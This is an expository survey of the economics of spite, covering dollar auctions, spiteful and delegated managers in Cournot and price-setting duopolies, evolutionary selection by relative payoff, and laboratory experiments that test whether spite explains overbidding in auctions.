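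A malicious player can do more harm when its budget is smaller than its selfish rival's. Waniek and colleagues analyse a purely malicious player, which cares only about its rival's loss. If the prize is worth 20 and the malicious player is richer, the selfish player opens with 19, the malicious player bids 20, and the selfish player gives up because it knows it can't outlast its rival. It loses 19. If the malicious player has only 80 and the selfish player has 100, the selfish player keeps bidding because it knows it can win in the end. It eventually pays 81 for the same prize, a loss of 61. The poorer malicious player does more harm whenever its budget exceeds twice the value of the prize minus 2, or 38 in this example.

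### Mixed strategies and uncertainty

Waniek and colleagues suggest that spite may partly explain why people keep raising their bids in experiments. But their results for two informed players assume that both know the budgets and spite weights exactly and that neither randomises. The chain of reasoning from 100 down to 5 fails if the players are unsure where it starts.

Players can escalate without spite once these assumptions change. As Waniek and colleagues report, Leininger showed in 1989 that the dollar auction also has equilibria in which selfish players randomise and escalate. Demange showed in 1992 that when players are uncertain about each other's strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation.

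But allowing players to randomise is not always enough. *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2006) studies selfish bidders who know each other's values and budgets. If budgets are unlimited and players can raise their bids by only one unit at a time, there is an equilibrium in which each player gives up at each turn with a probability of one unit divided by the value of the prize. For a prize worth about 20 units, that probability is about 5%, and the players make about 19 raises on average before one of them quits, so they spend nearly the whole value of the prize. This equilibrium disappears if even one player has a known, finite budget. Then, assuming that the value of the prize is not a whole number of bidding units, which rules out exact ties, either the first player drops out immediately or it makes one bid and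 the other drops out.

Escalating bids are therefore weak evidence of spite. The players may be spiteful, uncertain about each other's budgets, or unable to follow O'Neill's argument. Telling them each other's budgets would rule out the uncertainty, but it wouldn't separate spite from faulty reasoning.

Repeating the auction also lets an unsuspecting player learn. *Repeated Dollar Auctions* (Waniek, Tran-Thanh and Michalak, 2016) considers a player who faces the same opponent many times without knowing its motives. After each auction, a learning algorithm gives more weight to bidding strategies that would have done well. The player's average result approaches that of the best single strategy it could have used throughout, so if never bidding is one of the options, its average loss to a malicious opponent must shrink towards zero. When a selfish player and a malicious one both use the algorithm,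 their average results approach those of an equilibrium.

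## Relative profit in product markets and the survival of spiteful preferences

Spite usually costs a bidder some of its own profit. But in some product markets, a spiteful firm earns more than a selfish firm would in its place, because its rival competes less aggressively. Even an owner who cares only about profit may therefore want a spiteful manager.

### A quantity-setting duopoly

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. They choose their outputs, q₁ and q₂, at the same time, and the product sells at a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Cournot, who analysed it in 1838. If firm 1 is selfish, it maximises its own profit, q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂), so its best output is (1 − q₂)/2. Two selfish firms therefore produce 1/3 each. The price is 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9.

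Now suppose firm 1 has α = 1, so it maximises its own profit minus its rival's:

(q₁ − q₂)(1 − q₁ − q₂).

As firm 1 raises its output, this difference changes at a rate of 1 − 2q₁, so firm 1 produces 1/2 whatever its rival does. A selfish rival does best to produce 1/4, which makes the price 1/4. The spiteful firm earns 1/8, more than the 1/9 it would earn if both firms were selfish, and its rival earns 1/16.

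The spiteful firm gains only because its rival cuts output. If the rival had kept producing 1/3, the price would have been 1/6 and the spiteful firm would have earned 1/12, less than 1/9. In a second-price auction, a selfish rival bids its value whoever it faces, so the spiteful bidder can't make it bid less and only loses money.

For any other spite weight, a firm facing a selfish rival produces (1 + α)/(3 + α) and earns (1 + α)/(3 + α)². This profit exceeds 1/9 for every α between 0 and 3 and is highest at α = 1, where the firm produces 1/2. A selfish firm would also produce 1/2 if it could commit to its output before its rival chose, so a relative-payoff objective gives the firm the same advantage as moving first.

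The advantage of spite disappears if both firms are spiteful. Two firms with α = 1 each produce 1/2, which drives the price down to their cost of zero, so neither earns anything. Either would earn 1/16 if it alone were selfish. Each firm therefore wants to be the only spiteful one, as in a game of chicken.

### Price competition

A selfish rival responds differently when firms set prices. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, use a model in which the firms' products are similar but not identical. If customers treat the products as moderately close substitutes, a firm charging p₁ against a rival's p₂ might sell

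1 − p₁ + p₂/2.

With no costs, two selfish firms each charge 2/3 and earn 4/9, or about 0.444. A firm with α = 1 charges 1/2 whatever its rival charges. The selfish rival then lowers its price from 2/3 to 5/8, which takes customers away from the spiteful firm. The table gives the profits in both kinds of market, but the two columns use different demand formulas, so profits can only be compared within a column.

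| Spite weights of firms 1 and 2 | Profits when firms set quantities | Profits when firms set prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.111 and 0.111 | 0.444 and 0.444 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.125 and 0.063 | 0.406 and 0.391 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.375 and 0.375 |

The spiteful firm earns more than its selfish rival in both markets. In the price-setting market, though, it would earn even more by being selfish, whether its rival is selfish or spiteful.

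### When spiteful players beat selfish ones

The best-known general result about spite in such games comes from *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi 1997; journal version 2000). The result compares spiteful players' payoffs with their rivals' payoffs, not with what they would have earned if they were selfish. Economists call preferences negatively interdependent when other people's gains lower one's own utility. In this model, the utility of a player with such preferences rises with its own payoff and with the ratio of its payoff to the average.

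Payoffs can't be negative, and the game must be symmetric, meaning that all players have the same options and payoff rule. Koçkesen and colleagues consider equilibria in which all the selfish players choose one action and all the spiteful players choose one action. If the two actions differ, each spiteful player earns strictly more than each selfish player under any of the following sets of conditions.

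| How actions interact | Spiteful players | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic complements | Any number, with at least one selfish player | The player with the higher action always earns more, or always earns less |
| Strategic complements | One | None |
| Strategic substitutes | Any number, with at least one selfish player | Higher actions earn more and harm others, or earn less and help others; selfish players alone would have only one equilibrium |
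| Strategic substitutes | One | Higher actions always harm others, or always help them; selfish players alone would have only one equilibrium |

Actions are strategic complements if a higher action by one player makes a higher action more worthwhile for the others, as with prices in the example above, and strategic substitutes if it makes one less worthwhile, as with outputs. For substitutes, the theorem also assumes that everyone earns a positive payoff in equilibrium, that players choose from a continuous and bounded range of actions, and that payoffs vary smoothly enough for best replies to be well behaved.

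The proof for two players and strategic complements is short. Suppose the selfish player chooses a, the spiteful player chooses b, and the selfish player is ahead. The selfish player prefers a to b when its rival plays b. Under strategic complements, a higher action becomes more worthwhile when the rival's action is higher, and a lower action when the rival's is lower, so a is even more worthwhile against a rival who plays a. The spiteful player could therefore raise its own payoff by switching to a, and it would also draw level with its rival. It would want to switch, so the original pair of actions can't be an equilibrium.

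The case of strategic substitutes requires a single equilibrium because a spiteful player can otherwise get stuck in the weaker position. Koçkesen and colleagues illustrate this with a game of chicken. A player who fights gets 15 and one who yields gets 5, but each gets 1 if both fight and 10 if both yield. If the selfish player fights, a spiteful player may yield to get 5 instead of 1, even though this leaves it 10 behind. With the weighted formula used in the auction models, the spiteful player yields whenever α is below 2/7.

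A player with α = 1 and a single rival never finishes behind in a symmetric game, because it could draw level by copying its rival. The theorem therefore matters most for players who care about both their own payoff and their relative position. It doesn't literally cover those who maximise a weighted difference. A firm that is behind can shrink the gap by halving both firms' profits, which a pure difference-maximiser would welcome. The theorem's utilities rule out this preference, because the firm's own profit falls while its ratio to the average stays the same. Koçkesen and colleagues say they can adapt one of their proofs to a contract based on such a difference.

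The theorem gives sufficient conditions, and Koçkesen and colleagues leave a full characterisation open. In *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games*, Hehenkamp finds that the advantage extends to games with neither strategic complements nor strategic substitutes, and applies his conditions to two-player contests.

### Managers who gain from a competitor's losses

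Owners can gain the advantage of spite without being spiteful themselves. In the 1980s, the economists John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Steven Sklivas developed a theory of strategic delegation, in which each owner chooses a manager's incentives and the managers then compete. According to Koçkesen and colleagues, Vickers considered managers who maximise their own firm's profit minus a multiple of the average profit. With two firms and a multiple of 1, such a manager has the same objective as a player with α = 1.

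Suppose both owners in the quantity-setting duopoly can choose their managers' spite weights and each manager knows the other's contract. If the rival manager has a weight of α₂, an owner's most profitable choice is

α₁ = (1 − α₂)/(1 + 3α₂).

An owner facing a selfish manager should therefore choose a weight of 1, and an owner facing a manager with a weight of 1 should choose 0. Each owner's choice is the best response to the other's when both weights are 1/3. Each manager then produces 3/8, the price is 1/4, and each firm earns about 0.094. Each firm would earn more, about 0.111, if both managers were selfish, but either owner could then gain by hiring a spiteful one.

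Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, reach a similar result with contracts that don't mention the competitor. In their model, owners reward managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. A manager paid partly for sales gives less weight to production costs and so produces more, which leads the rival manager to produce less. To compare this with the duopoly above, suppose each unit costs c to make and the product sells for 1 + c − Q. If managers maximised profit, the price would be c + 1/3 and each firm would earn 1/9. With the contracts that owners choose in equilibrium, the price is c + 1/5 and each firm earns 2/25. A firm that rewards sales can look spiteful to its competitor even though nobody in it cares about the competitor's profit.

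When firms set prices, owners instead want managers who are known to charge high prices, because this encourages the rival firm to do the same. Fershtman and Judd's owners therefore penalise sales. In Miller and Pazgal's model, managers' contracts depend on both firms' profits, and owners put a positive weight on the rival's profit. In the price-setting example above, this weight is 1/3, which raises prices from 0.667 to 0.75 and each firm's profit from 0.444 to 0.469.

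If firms selling the same two products set quantities instead, the owners choose a spite weight of 0.2. This lowers profits from 0.48 to 0.469, the same level as under price-setting, and the price is again 0.75. Miller and Pazgal prove that this equivalence holds for any linear demand that meets their basic conditions. Price-setting is more competitive than quantity-setting when managers maximise profit, but owners choose incentives that remove the difference. *On the (non) existence of a price equilibrium in delegation games*, a later critique, argues that under price-setting a firm may have an incentive to undercut its rival, which would leave the model without an equilibrium.

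Fershtman and Judd also doubted that firms could openly use contracts that reward a competitor's success, since these might be illegal because they clearly help firms collude. Contracts that reward a manager for beating competitors would face fewer legal obstacles, and owners can have an innocent reason for writing them. If a recession hurts every firm in an industry, relative profit may be a better measure of a manager's effort than profit alone. Koçkesen and colleagues point out that an owner who adopts such a contract for this reason may gain a strategic advantage without planning to.

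### Secret contracts and hidden motives

All these delegation results require a firm's rival to know the firm's objective. If a selfish firm believes that its rival is also selfish, it produces 1/3. A rival with α = 1 that produces 1/2 then earns only 1/12, so spite lowers its profit when the other firm doesn't know about it.

Announcing a contract may not be enough to make a rival cut its output. Suppose an owner publicly gives its manager an α of 1, and the rival responds by cutting its output to 1/4. The owner's most profitable output is now 3/8, which would earn 0.141 instead of 0.125, so the owner would like to tell the manager privately to produce less. A rival who expects this has no reason to believe the announcement. If both firms reason this way, they return to producing 1/3 each.

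Fershtman and Judd reply that contracts usually last a long time, that managers would learn each other's true incentives by competing repeatedly, and that every owner wants rivals to know its own manager's incentives. But an owner who wants a rival to know about a contract could still change it secretly. Repeated competition also introduces possibilities that their two-stage model excludes, as they acknowledge, and some of these could make the firms less aggressive.

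They also suggest that an owner could hire somebody already known to be aggressive. This better addresses the problem of secret changes, because an owner can't change a person's temperament as easily as a contract. The same point could apply to envy, if people find it hard to conceal or suppress. The theory assumes that rivals can recognise spite accurately enough to respond to it, but whether they can do so in real markets is an empirical question.

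A different objection is that owners could order a fixed output. If one owner orders its manager to produce 1/3, the other can't influence that manager and does best to order 1/3 as well. Both firms then earn more than they would with aggressive managers. Fershtman and Judd accept that this would be the more plausible outcome if owners knew demand and costs in advance. They argue that owners usually don't, and therefore need managers who can adjust output to conditions. Cost uncertainty also reduces how far owners distort incentives, unless the firms' costs move together. As the number of firms grows, each manager has less influence over the others, so the owners' incentives to distort disappear.

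### Selection by relative payoff

Spite can spread unnoticed if firms survive by outperforming their competitors. Economists such as Milton Friedman had long defended the assumption of profit maximisation by arguing that firms that fail to maximise profit will not survive. Schaffer argues in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that this isn't generally true when firms have market power. A firm that gives up some profit may harm its competitors more than itself, like the contestant who overspends in a lottery contest.

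If two firms in the quantity-setting duopoly each produce 1/3 and one switches to 1/2 while the other does not react, the switching firm's profit falls from 0.111 to 0.083, but its rival's falls further, to 0.056. The aggressive firm therefore has the advantage if the more profitable firm survives or grows. Spite has the same effect when firms set prices. If both firms charge 2/3 and one cuts its price to 1/2, its profit falls from 0.444 to 0.417, while its rival's falls further, to 0.389.

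The standard theory of evolutionary stability doesn't capture this because it assumes an infinite population, in which one individual can't noticeably affect the average payoff of the others. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extends the theory to finite populations, where a newcomer who behaves differently changes the average payoff with which its own is compared.

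Suppose N firms meet in random pairs, and one of them changes its output from the usual q to x. Any other firm meets it with probability 1/(N − 1). Writing π(x, q) for the profit of a firm that produces x against a rival producing q, the newcomer's average lead over the others is

π(x, q) − π(q, x)/(N − 1),

minus a term that doesn't depend on x. For q to be stable, no x may give the newcomer a positive lead. Selection therefore favours firms that act as if they had a spite weight of 1/(N − 1), as in the lottery contests. With 11 firms, the weight is 0.1 and the stable output is about 0.345, only slightly above the selfish 0.333.

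Spite doesn't become less advantageous as the number of firms grows if they all sell in one market. If N firms each produce q and one raises its output to x, its profit exceeds each rival's by (x − q) times the difference between price and unit cost. A firm can therefore get ahead by producing more as long as the price exceeds the unit cost. Only the competitive outcome, in which the two are equal, is stable, whether there are two firms or twenty. Spite becomes less advantageous when a firm must also outperform firms that it doesn't harm.

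The argument therefore depends on which firms count as the population. If investors compare a firm only with its direct competitors, selection favours spite. But if they can move their money to any other industry, two firms that have driven their profits to zero will both lose capital, even if neither is behind the other. The survival argument works best in industries where firms can't easily leave and where outsiders judge them against one another.

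Visible spite can survive even in a large population if it can raise a firm's own profit. Suppose many firms, some selfish and some with α = 1, meet in random pairs in the quantity-setting market and recognise each other's type. If a proportion s are spiteful, a spiteful firm earns (1 − s)/8 on average, and a selfish one earns (1 − s)/9 + s/16. These profits are equal at s = 2/11, so spiteful firms settle at about 18% of the population. In the price-setting market, selfish firms earn more than spiteful ones against either type of rival, so the spiteful firms die out. Hidden spite disappears in a large population in both markets, because rivals concede nothing to it and it barely affects the average profit.

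Koçkesen and colleagues compare their theorem with this form of selection. In a two-player game, spiteful players can have a strategic advantage over rivals who respond to them only if, at some selfish equilibrium, a player can also get ahead by harming a rival who doesn't respond. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee an advantage, because the spiteful player may end up behind once the rival adjusts.

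### Imitation in theory and in the laboratory

Firms that copy whoever earns the most can also end up competing as if they were spiteful. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) studies such firms in a Cournot market where they occasionally try a different output at random. It shows that when these experiments are rare, the firms spend almost all their time at the competitive (Walrasian) outcome.

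For example, suppose two firms produce 1/3 each and one raises its output to 0.4. The price falls to 0.267, so that firm earns 0.107 and the other earns 0.089. The other firm therefore copies the increase, and each then earns only 0.08. Imitation continues to favor increases in output until the price falls to cost. If a firm then cuts its output, the price rises slightly, but its rival sells more at that price and earns more, so the rival does not copy the cut. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extends the result to contests, the use of common resources and some forms of price competition.

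*Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) shows that the theory depends on firms having identical costs. Its market has three firms with no production costs, and the price is 120 minus total output. Each firm produces 30 in the selfish equilibrium and 40 in the competitive one. If one firm at the competitive outcome cuts its output to 39, the price rises from 0 to 1. That firm earns 39 while the others earn 40, so they don't copy the cut.

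If the first firm also receives a fixed bonus of 50, it earns 89 after the cut, and the others copy its lower output because they mistakenly think that explains its success. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that with any such advantage, however small, firms that can adjust output in small enough steps spend some of their time at every possible common output in the long run. In 60-round simulations, the bonus raised average profits, excluding the bonus itself, by 35% to 38%.

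They then tested this with 45 students in London, who played in fixed groups of three for 60 rounds. In seven groups, all three players had the same payoff formula, and in the other eight, one player had the bonus. Each round, the students chose one of 40 numbered actions, which corresponded to outputs from 20 to 40. They were paid for their own points. Nobody told them the payoff formula, but after each round they saw what everyone in their group had chosen and earned.

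The bonus made no significant difference. Average output was 34.1 without it and 34.7 with it, and profits were 40% and 42% below those of the selfish equilibrium. The most common choice in both treatments was the competitive output of 40, although the averages were only about halfway between the selfish and competitive levels. Three equally spiteful firms that knew the formula would have produced the same average output in equilibrium if they had put a weight of about 0.25 on each rival's profit. They would have needed a weight of 0.5 to reach the competitive outcome.

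The students had no formula from which to calculate a best reply, so the design strongly encouraged them to copy one another. But Apesteguia and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, by Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) and by Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in which people competed harder after seeing their rivals' choices and profits, even when they had enough information to play the selfish equilibrium. Those who had only the information needed for a best reply settled at that equilibrium. People who see a rival's profit can copy a successful choice, but they may also envy the rival, and researchers can't tell the two effects apart from average outputs alone.

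## Laboratory experiments: does spite explain overbidding?

In a laboratory auction, the experimenter assigns each participant a value for an imaginary item and pays the winner that value minus the price. The experimenter therefore knows every value and can measure overbidding directly, which is rarely possible in a real sale.

Morgan and colleagues proposed spite as a single explanation for three findings from laboratory auctions. People bid more in first-price auctions than selfish, risk-neutral bidders would. Many bid above their values in second-price auctions. They overbid much less in English auctions, although a selfish bidder with private values should treat English and second-price auctions alike.

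### How much people overbid

In Holt and Sherman's two-bidder first-price auctions, which Morgan and colleagues cite, bids rose by 0.667 for each extra unit of value v, compared with 0.5 for selfish, risk-neutral bidders. The fitted line's intercept was close to zero, so the line was almost exactly 2v/3. This fits either spite of α = 1 or the equivalent degree of risk aversion.

Results for second-price auctions vary more. According to *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, Kagel and Levin found that 58% to 67% of bids exceeded the bidder's value, and Harstad found severe overbidding that didn't decline over time. Several other experiments found mostly truthful bids. Some of the disagreement comes from the rules. Morgan and colleagues point out that Cox, Roberson and Smith (1982) prohibited bids above value in at least one such experiment.

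The best-known comparison of second-price and English auctions is Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987). Participants overbid in the second-price auctions, but in the English auctions their bids quickly converged on the selfish equilibrium. The bidders' values were affiliated, so a high value for one bidder made high values for the others more likely. Economists apply the result to independent values too, because a selfish bidder should bid truthfully in either case. But a spiteful bidder's best bid depends on how the rivals' values are distributed, so the experiment is a less direct test of spite.

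### Other explanations

Risk aversion is the main alternative to spite as an explanation for overbidding in first-price auctions, but it doesn't explain why people bid above their values in second-price auctions. It also doesn't explain bidding in auctions where the winner pays the third-highest bid. Risk-averse bidders should bid less than risk-neutral ones there, but *Spite vs. risk* reports that Kagel and Levin's participants bid more.

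People may also enjoy winning, which in the simplest version of this idea raises every bid by a similar amount.

A third possibility is that people overbid by mistake and the auction doesn't correct them. Suppose values are evenly spread between 0 and 100, and a bidder with a value of 40 bids 50 against one truthful rival in a second-price auction. The bidder loses money only if the rival's value lies between 40 and 50. This happens 10% of the time and the average loss is then 5, so the expected loss is only 0.5 per auction. In an English auction, the same bidder sees the price pass 40 before committing to pay more. Kagel, Harstad and Levin used this difference in feedback to explain why people overbid less in English auctions.

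Later experiments fit this account. Harstad (2000) and Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2011) found less overbidding among people who had previously lost money by overbidding. But weak feedback only explains why a mistake lasts, and Morgan and colleagues object that it does little to explain why people overbid in the first place. Georganas, Levin and McGee (2016), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, suggest that people overbid because they are too optimistic about what a higher bid could gain them.

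Economists have also suggested that first-price bidders anticipate the regret of losing an item they could have bought at a profit. *Spite vs. risk* reports that Katuščák and colleagues could not replicate the evidence for this with a larger sample.

The table compares four explanations. The last column is the most useful for telling them apart, because it covers people who know they will probably lose.

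| Explanation | First-price auction | Second-price auction | Second-price bidder who learns that a rival has a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | Overbids, more at high values | Overbids, more at low values | Raises its bid towards the rival's value |
| Risk aversion | Overbids, more at high values | Bids its value | Still bids its value |
| Joy of winning | Overbids by a fixed amount | Overbids by a fixed amount | Does not change its bid |
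| Mistakes | No clear pattern | Overbids or underbids, less often with experience | No more likely to overbid than other bidders |

### Telling bidders about their rivals

Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, tested these predictions by changing what people knew about their rivals. They recruited 80 economics undergraduates, half for first-price auctions and half for second-price auctions. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of four and gave each person a value between 0 and 100 tokens, with each token worth eight cents.

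Each group then held three auctions with the same values. In the first, people knew only their own value. Before the second, the experimenters divided the group into two pairs and told each person their partner's value. Before the third, they revealed all four values. Nobody learned any results until the round was over, so the three auctions differed only in what people knew about their rivals' values.

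A selfish bidder should ignore this information in a second-price auction, but many participants didn't.

| What second-price bidders knew | Truthful bids | Overbids | Underbids | Overbids, last ten rounds | Underbids, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own value only | 77.3% | 14.5% | 8.8% | 12.0% | 2.5% |
| One rival's value | 66.4% | 21.7% | 11.9% | 22.0% | 5.5% |
| All rivals' values | 58.4% | 25.1% | 16.5% | 25.3% | 12.3% |

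Underbidding became less common with practice, which suggests that much of it was a mistake. Overbidding declined slightly when people knew only their own value, and hardly at all otherwise.

The increase in overbidding came from people who learned that they were likely to lose. Among those whose partner turned out to have a higher value, the proportion who overbid rose from 13.8% in the first auction to 31.6% in the second. Among those whose partner had a lower value, it fell from 14.2% to 11.9%. Some of the people with a higher value than their partner learned in the third auction that somebody in the other pair had a higher value than they did, and the proportion of them who overbid rose from 10.2% to 28.5%. The same people with the same values therefore overbid more once they knew that overbidding was unlikely to make them win.

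Spite also predicts which losers should overbid. When all four values are known, only the second-highest bidder can expect to set the price. People with the second-highest value raised their bids by about 0.2 tokens for each extra token in the highest value. People with the two lowest values did not respond appreciably to it. Their overbids were probably mistakes, because they had little chance of affecting what the winner paid.

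When bidders knew everyone's values, only about 11% of overbids by those with lower values reached or exceeded the highest value, and many were just below it. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that joy of winning can explain at most a tenth of such overbids. This limit is too low, because joy of winning can also produce bids well below the highest value. Someone with a value of 40 who would pay 5 extra for the pleasure of winning bids 45 without any spite, even against a rival with a value of 70. The cluster of bids just below the highest value is better evidence against joy of winning, because a fixed pleasure in winning gives people no reason to aim there.

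After the experiment, the participants answered a questionnaire about whether they had ever bid above their value and, if so, why. It included no suggested reasons. Of the 40 people in the second-price auctions, 24 said they had overbid, and half of them volunteered that they had wanted to reduce the winner's earnings. Some added that they did so only when they expected to lose. These explanations match how they bid, though people may describe their motives inaccurately.

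Indifference could still explain part of the pattern. Someone who is certain to lose can bid almost anything below the winner's bid without changing their own earnings, so they may stop choosing carefully, which should increase both underbidding and overbidding. Among people whose partner had a higher value, underbids rose from 9.1% to 14.5%, but overbids rose by 17.8 percentage points. If indifference added as many overbids as underbids, it would account for about 5 of those points, leaving about 12 for spite.

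Cooper and Fang, in *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions*, studied two-bidder auctions in which people could get imprecise information about their rival's value, for free in some treatments and by buying it in others. People were more likely to overbid by small or medium amounts when they thought their rival's value was similar to their own, which Cooper and Fang attribute to a modified form of joy of winning. Large overbids were more common when people thought their rival's value was much higher. This fits spite better, because a large overbid against a strong rival is relatively safe and there is more surplus to take away.

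### First-price bids point to risk aversion

Andreoni and colleagues found a different pattern in the first-price half of their experiment. With four bidders who know only their own values, selfish, risk-neutral theory predicts bids of 0.75v. People who later turned out to be ahead of their partner bid about 0.79v. In the second auction, where theory predicts 0.67v unless the partner's value is higher than 0.67v, they bid about 0.70v. Both differences were small but statistically significant.

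In the third auction, the person with the highest value should bid the second-highest value, or one token more. People did this in 61% of cases and bid more in 27%. On average, bids followed the second-highest value almost exactly. People therefore overbid mainly when they were unsure about their rivals, as risk aversion predicts.

Spite instead predicts that the winner of the third auction will pay more than the second-highest value. If spite explained bids of 0.79v with four bidders, the spite weight would have to be about 0.26. Suppose the two highest values are 80 and 60. With this weight, the weaker bidder would rather win than let the stronger one buy at any price below (60 + 0.26 × 80)/1.26, or about 64, so the stronger bidder should have to pay at least 64. But people with the second-highest value bid above it only 8% of the time, and the average winning price includes no such premium.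 The proof that risk aversion and spite produce identical first-price bids assumes that bidders don't know their rivals' values, so revealing the values can distinguish the two explanations.

The second-price auctions provide another check. If everyone had a spite weight of 0.26, people who knew only their own values would overbid by 8.6 tokens on average. Only 14.5% of bids were overbids, and these exceeded value by about 15 tokens. That is an average of 2.2 tokens across all bids, even before subtracting underbids, and a common spite weight of about 0.05 would be enough to produce it. Different people took part in the two formats, so their preferences may have differed, but random assignment would have had to create a large difference between the groups to explain a fivefold gap in spite weight.

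The implied risk aversion is also modest. If utility is surplus raised to the power ρ, bids of 0.79v correspond to ρ = 0.79. Andreoni and colleagues report about 0.2, but in their bidding formula that figure is 1 − ρ. They also cite two other laboratory estimates of about 0.5, which would produce the bids of 2v/3 that Holt and Sherman found.

### Spite between two bidders who know each other's values

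Nishimura, Cason and colleagues designed the experiment in *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* to make spite easy to recognise. They recruited 84 economics students at Shinshu University in Japan. In some auctions, two bidders had values of 700 and 800 yen, and both knew this. The weaker bidder could bid 750 and halve the winner's surplus from 100 yen to 50. This cost the weaker bidder nothing as long as the stronger one bid more than 750. In other auctions, the values were random numbers between 500 and 800, and bidders knew only their own.

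When people knew both values in a second-price auction, those with a value of 700 overbid 47% of the time, compared with 20% for those with a value of 800. Across second-price and English auctions, 39 of the 84 students overbid in at least half of the auctions in which they had the lower value, while only eight underbid that often. When people knew only their own values, overbids and underbids were about equally common, and average bids were within 1% of value. In those auctions, bidders with the lower value were no more likely to overbid than their rivals.

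The weighted model of spite predicts overbidding in both conditions. Nishimura and colleagues propose a different model, in which people are spiteful only when they perceive hostility. When values are known, the stronger bidder can see a bid above 700 as an attempt to do harm. That bidder may then bid below 800, for example 740, so that a rival who bids 750 wins and loses 40 yen. This threat discourages very high overbids. When values are unknown, bidders can't tell who is ahead, so the model predicts truthful bids.

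In the second-price auctions, people with the higher value underbid more often than they overbid. In one pair that met repeatedly, the higher-value bidder underbid so much that the lower-value bidder won twice. But underbidding is weak evidence of retaliation. A selfish bidder who expects a rival to bid at most 750 gets the same result from bidding 760 as from bidding 800. A bidder with a fixed spite weight may also underbid, because it would rather lose than pay a price close to its value.

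A direct comparison doesn't support retaliation either. If people underbid to punish hostile rivals, those with the higher value should have bid less, relative to their values, when both values were known. Their bids weren't significantly lower. The corresponding increase for people with the lower value was significant only among the 39 who frequently overbid. The researchers had selected these people because they overbid when values were known, so random variation alone would make their bids look higher in that condition.

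The comparison of auction formats gives the reciprocal model more support. With two bidders, a fixed spite weight should produce the same bids in English and second-price auctions. The reciprocal model predicts fewer large overbids in the English auction, because the stronger bidder sees the price pass 700 yen and can react. Bidders with the lower value bid 750 or more an estimated 34% of the time in second-price auctions and 22% in English auctions. Among sales above 710, the price exceeded 740 in 54% of second-price auctions and 25% of English auctions.

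Small overbids, by contrast, were more common in the English auction. The estimated chance of any overbid was 58% in the English auction and 49% in the second-price auction, and average prices did not differ significantly. Better feedback could also explain why large overbids were rarer in the English auction, since the weaker bidder could see the risk grow as the price rose. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed spite weight is too simple, but it doesn't establish that retaliation is the missing factor.

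Some students kept the same opponent for six to ten auctions, while others changed opponents every time. Prices in the second-price and English auctions were about 29 yen lower when opponents stayed the same. A few pairs bid far below their values to keep prices down, which was more common when they met repeatedly.

### Measuring spite separately from bids

Experimenters who infer spite from overbidding risk counting mistakes as spite. A better method is to separately measure people's willingness to harm others and then test whether it predicts their bids.

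In the second-price auctions run by Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), people could revise their bids after seeing the highest one, so a loser could raise the winner's price without risking winning. Individual participants behaved consistently over time, but as a group they clustered near two extremes. This suggests that people differ greatly in how spiteful they are, so an average spite weight may describe few of them well.

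In *Spite vs. risk*, Kirchkamp and Mill used a version of this task. After a second-price auction, they told participants who had won and what the winner had bid. Losers could then raise their own bids to any level up to the winner's bid, but could not change who won. The researchers treated the size of this increase as one measure of spite.

A second measure was a questionnaire with 17 statements, including one about slowing down at a checkout when the next customer seems to be rushing you. In a third task, people made six choices about how to divide points between themselves and someone else. The option that gave the other person the most points always gave the chooser at least as many as any other option. In three of the choices, people could reduce the other person's points without losing any themselves. For instance, the chooser always received 70 points, while the other person received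 between 85 and 100. In the other three, people had to give up some of their own points to reduce the other person's, such as giving up 15 to take away 35.

Only 18% of the 244 participants harmed the other person at all in the division task, and 12% paid to do so. At the task's prices, someone maximising their own points minus α times the other's would pay for some harm if α, the spite weight, exceeded about 0.4. Most participants therefore appeared to have a spite weight far below the α = 1 needed to explain Holt and Sherman's first-price bids through spite alone. The 18% figure may overstate spite, because some choices could also reflect a dislike of inequality or a wish to be ahead.

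The three measures were only weakly correlated. The correlation was 0.14 between the two behavioural tasks, and 0.08 and 0.06 between the questionnaire and those tasks. The questionnaire may measure what people think they would do in everyday life, while the tasks measure what they do for money. Kirchkamp and Mill had no independent way to decide which measure was best, so they added the three standardised scores.

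### Does measured spite predict bids?

In *Spite vs. risk*, 106 participants also bid in first-price auctions, and another 138 bid in second-price all-pay auctions, in which the higher bidder wins and both bidders pay the lower bid. The all-pay format resembles a strike or price war, in which both sides bear costs until one gives up.

The all-pay format separates spite from risk aversion because the two push most bids in opposite directions. A spiteful bidder usually bids more, to raise the winner's price and keep the prize from the rival. A risk-averse bidder bids less because it fears paying a large bid and getting nothing. With values evenly spread between 0 and 100, a selfish, risk-neutral bidder with a value of 50 would bid about 19 in equilibrium, while a spiteful one with α = 0.66 would bid about 62. Spite lowers bids only at very high values, where selfish bidders already bid extremely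 large amounts.

In each of 15 rounds, people stated a bid for each of 11 possible values, from 0 to 100, and the computer used these bids in ten random auctions. Their opponents changed between rounds. In the all-pay auctions, most people bid more than predicted for selfish bidders, except at very high values. The theory of spite predicts this pattern. The best-fitting spite weight was 0.66, and allowing for risk aversion did not improve the fit.

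Measured spite also predicted these bids. Each extra point on the combined spite score was associated with a 3.7-unit higher overbid on average, while more risk-averse people bid less. At low values, the effect of spite increased with the bidder's value, as expected. At high values, spite should eventually have reduced bids, but the researchers found only a weaker increase.

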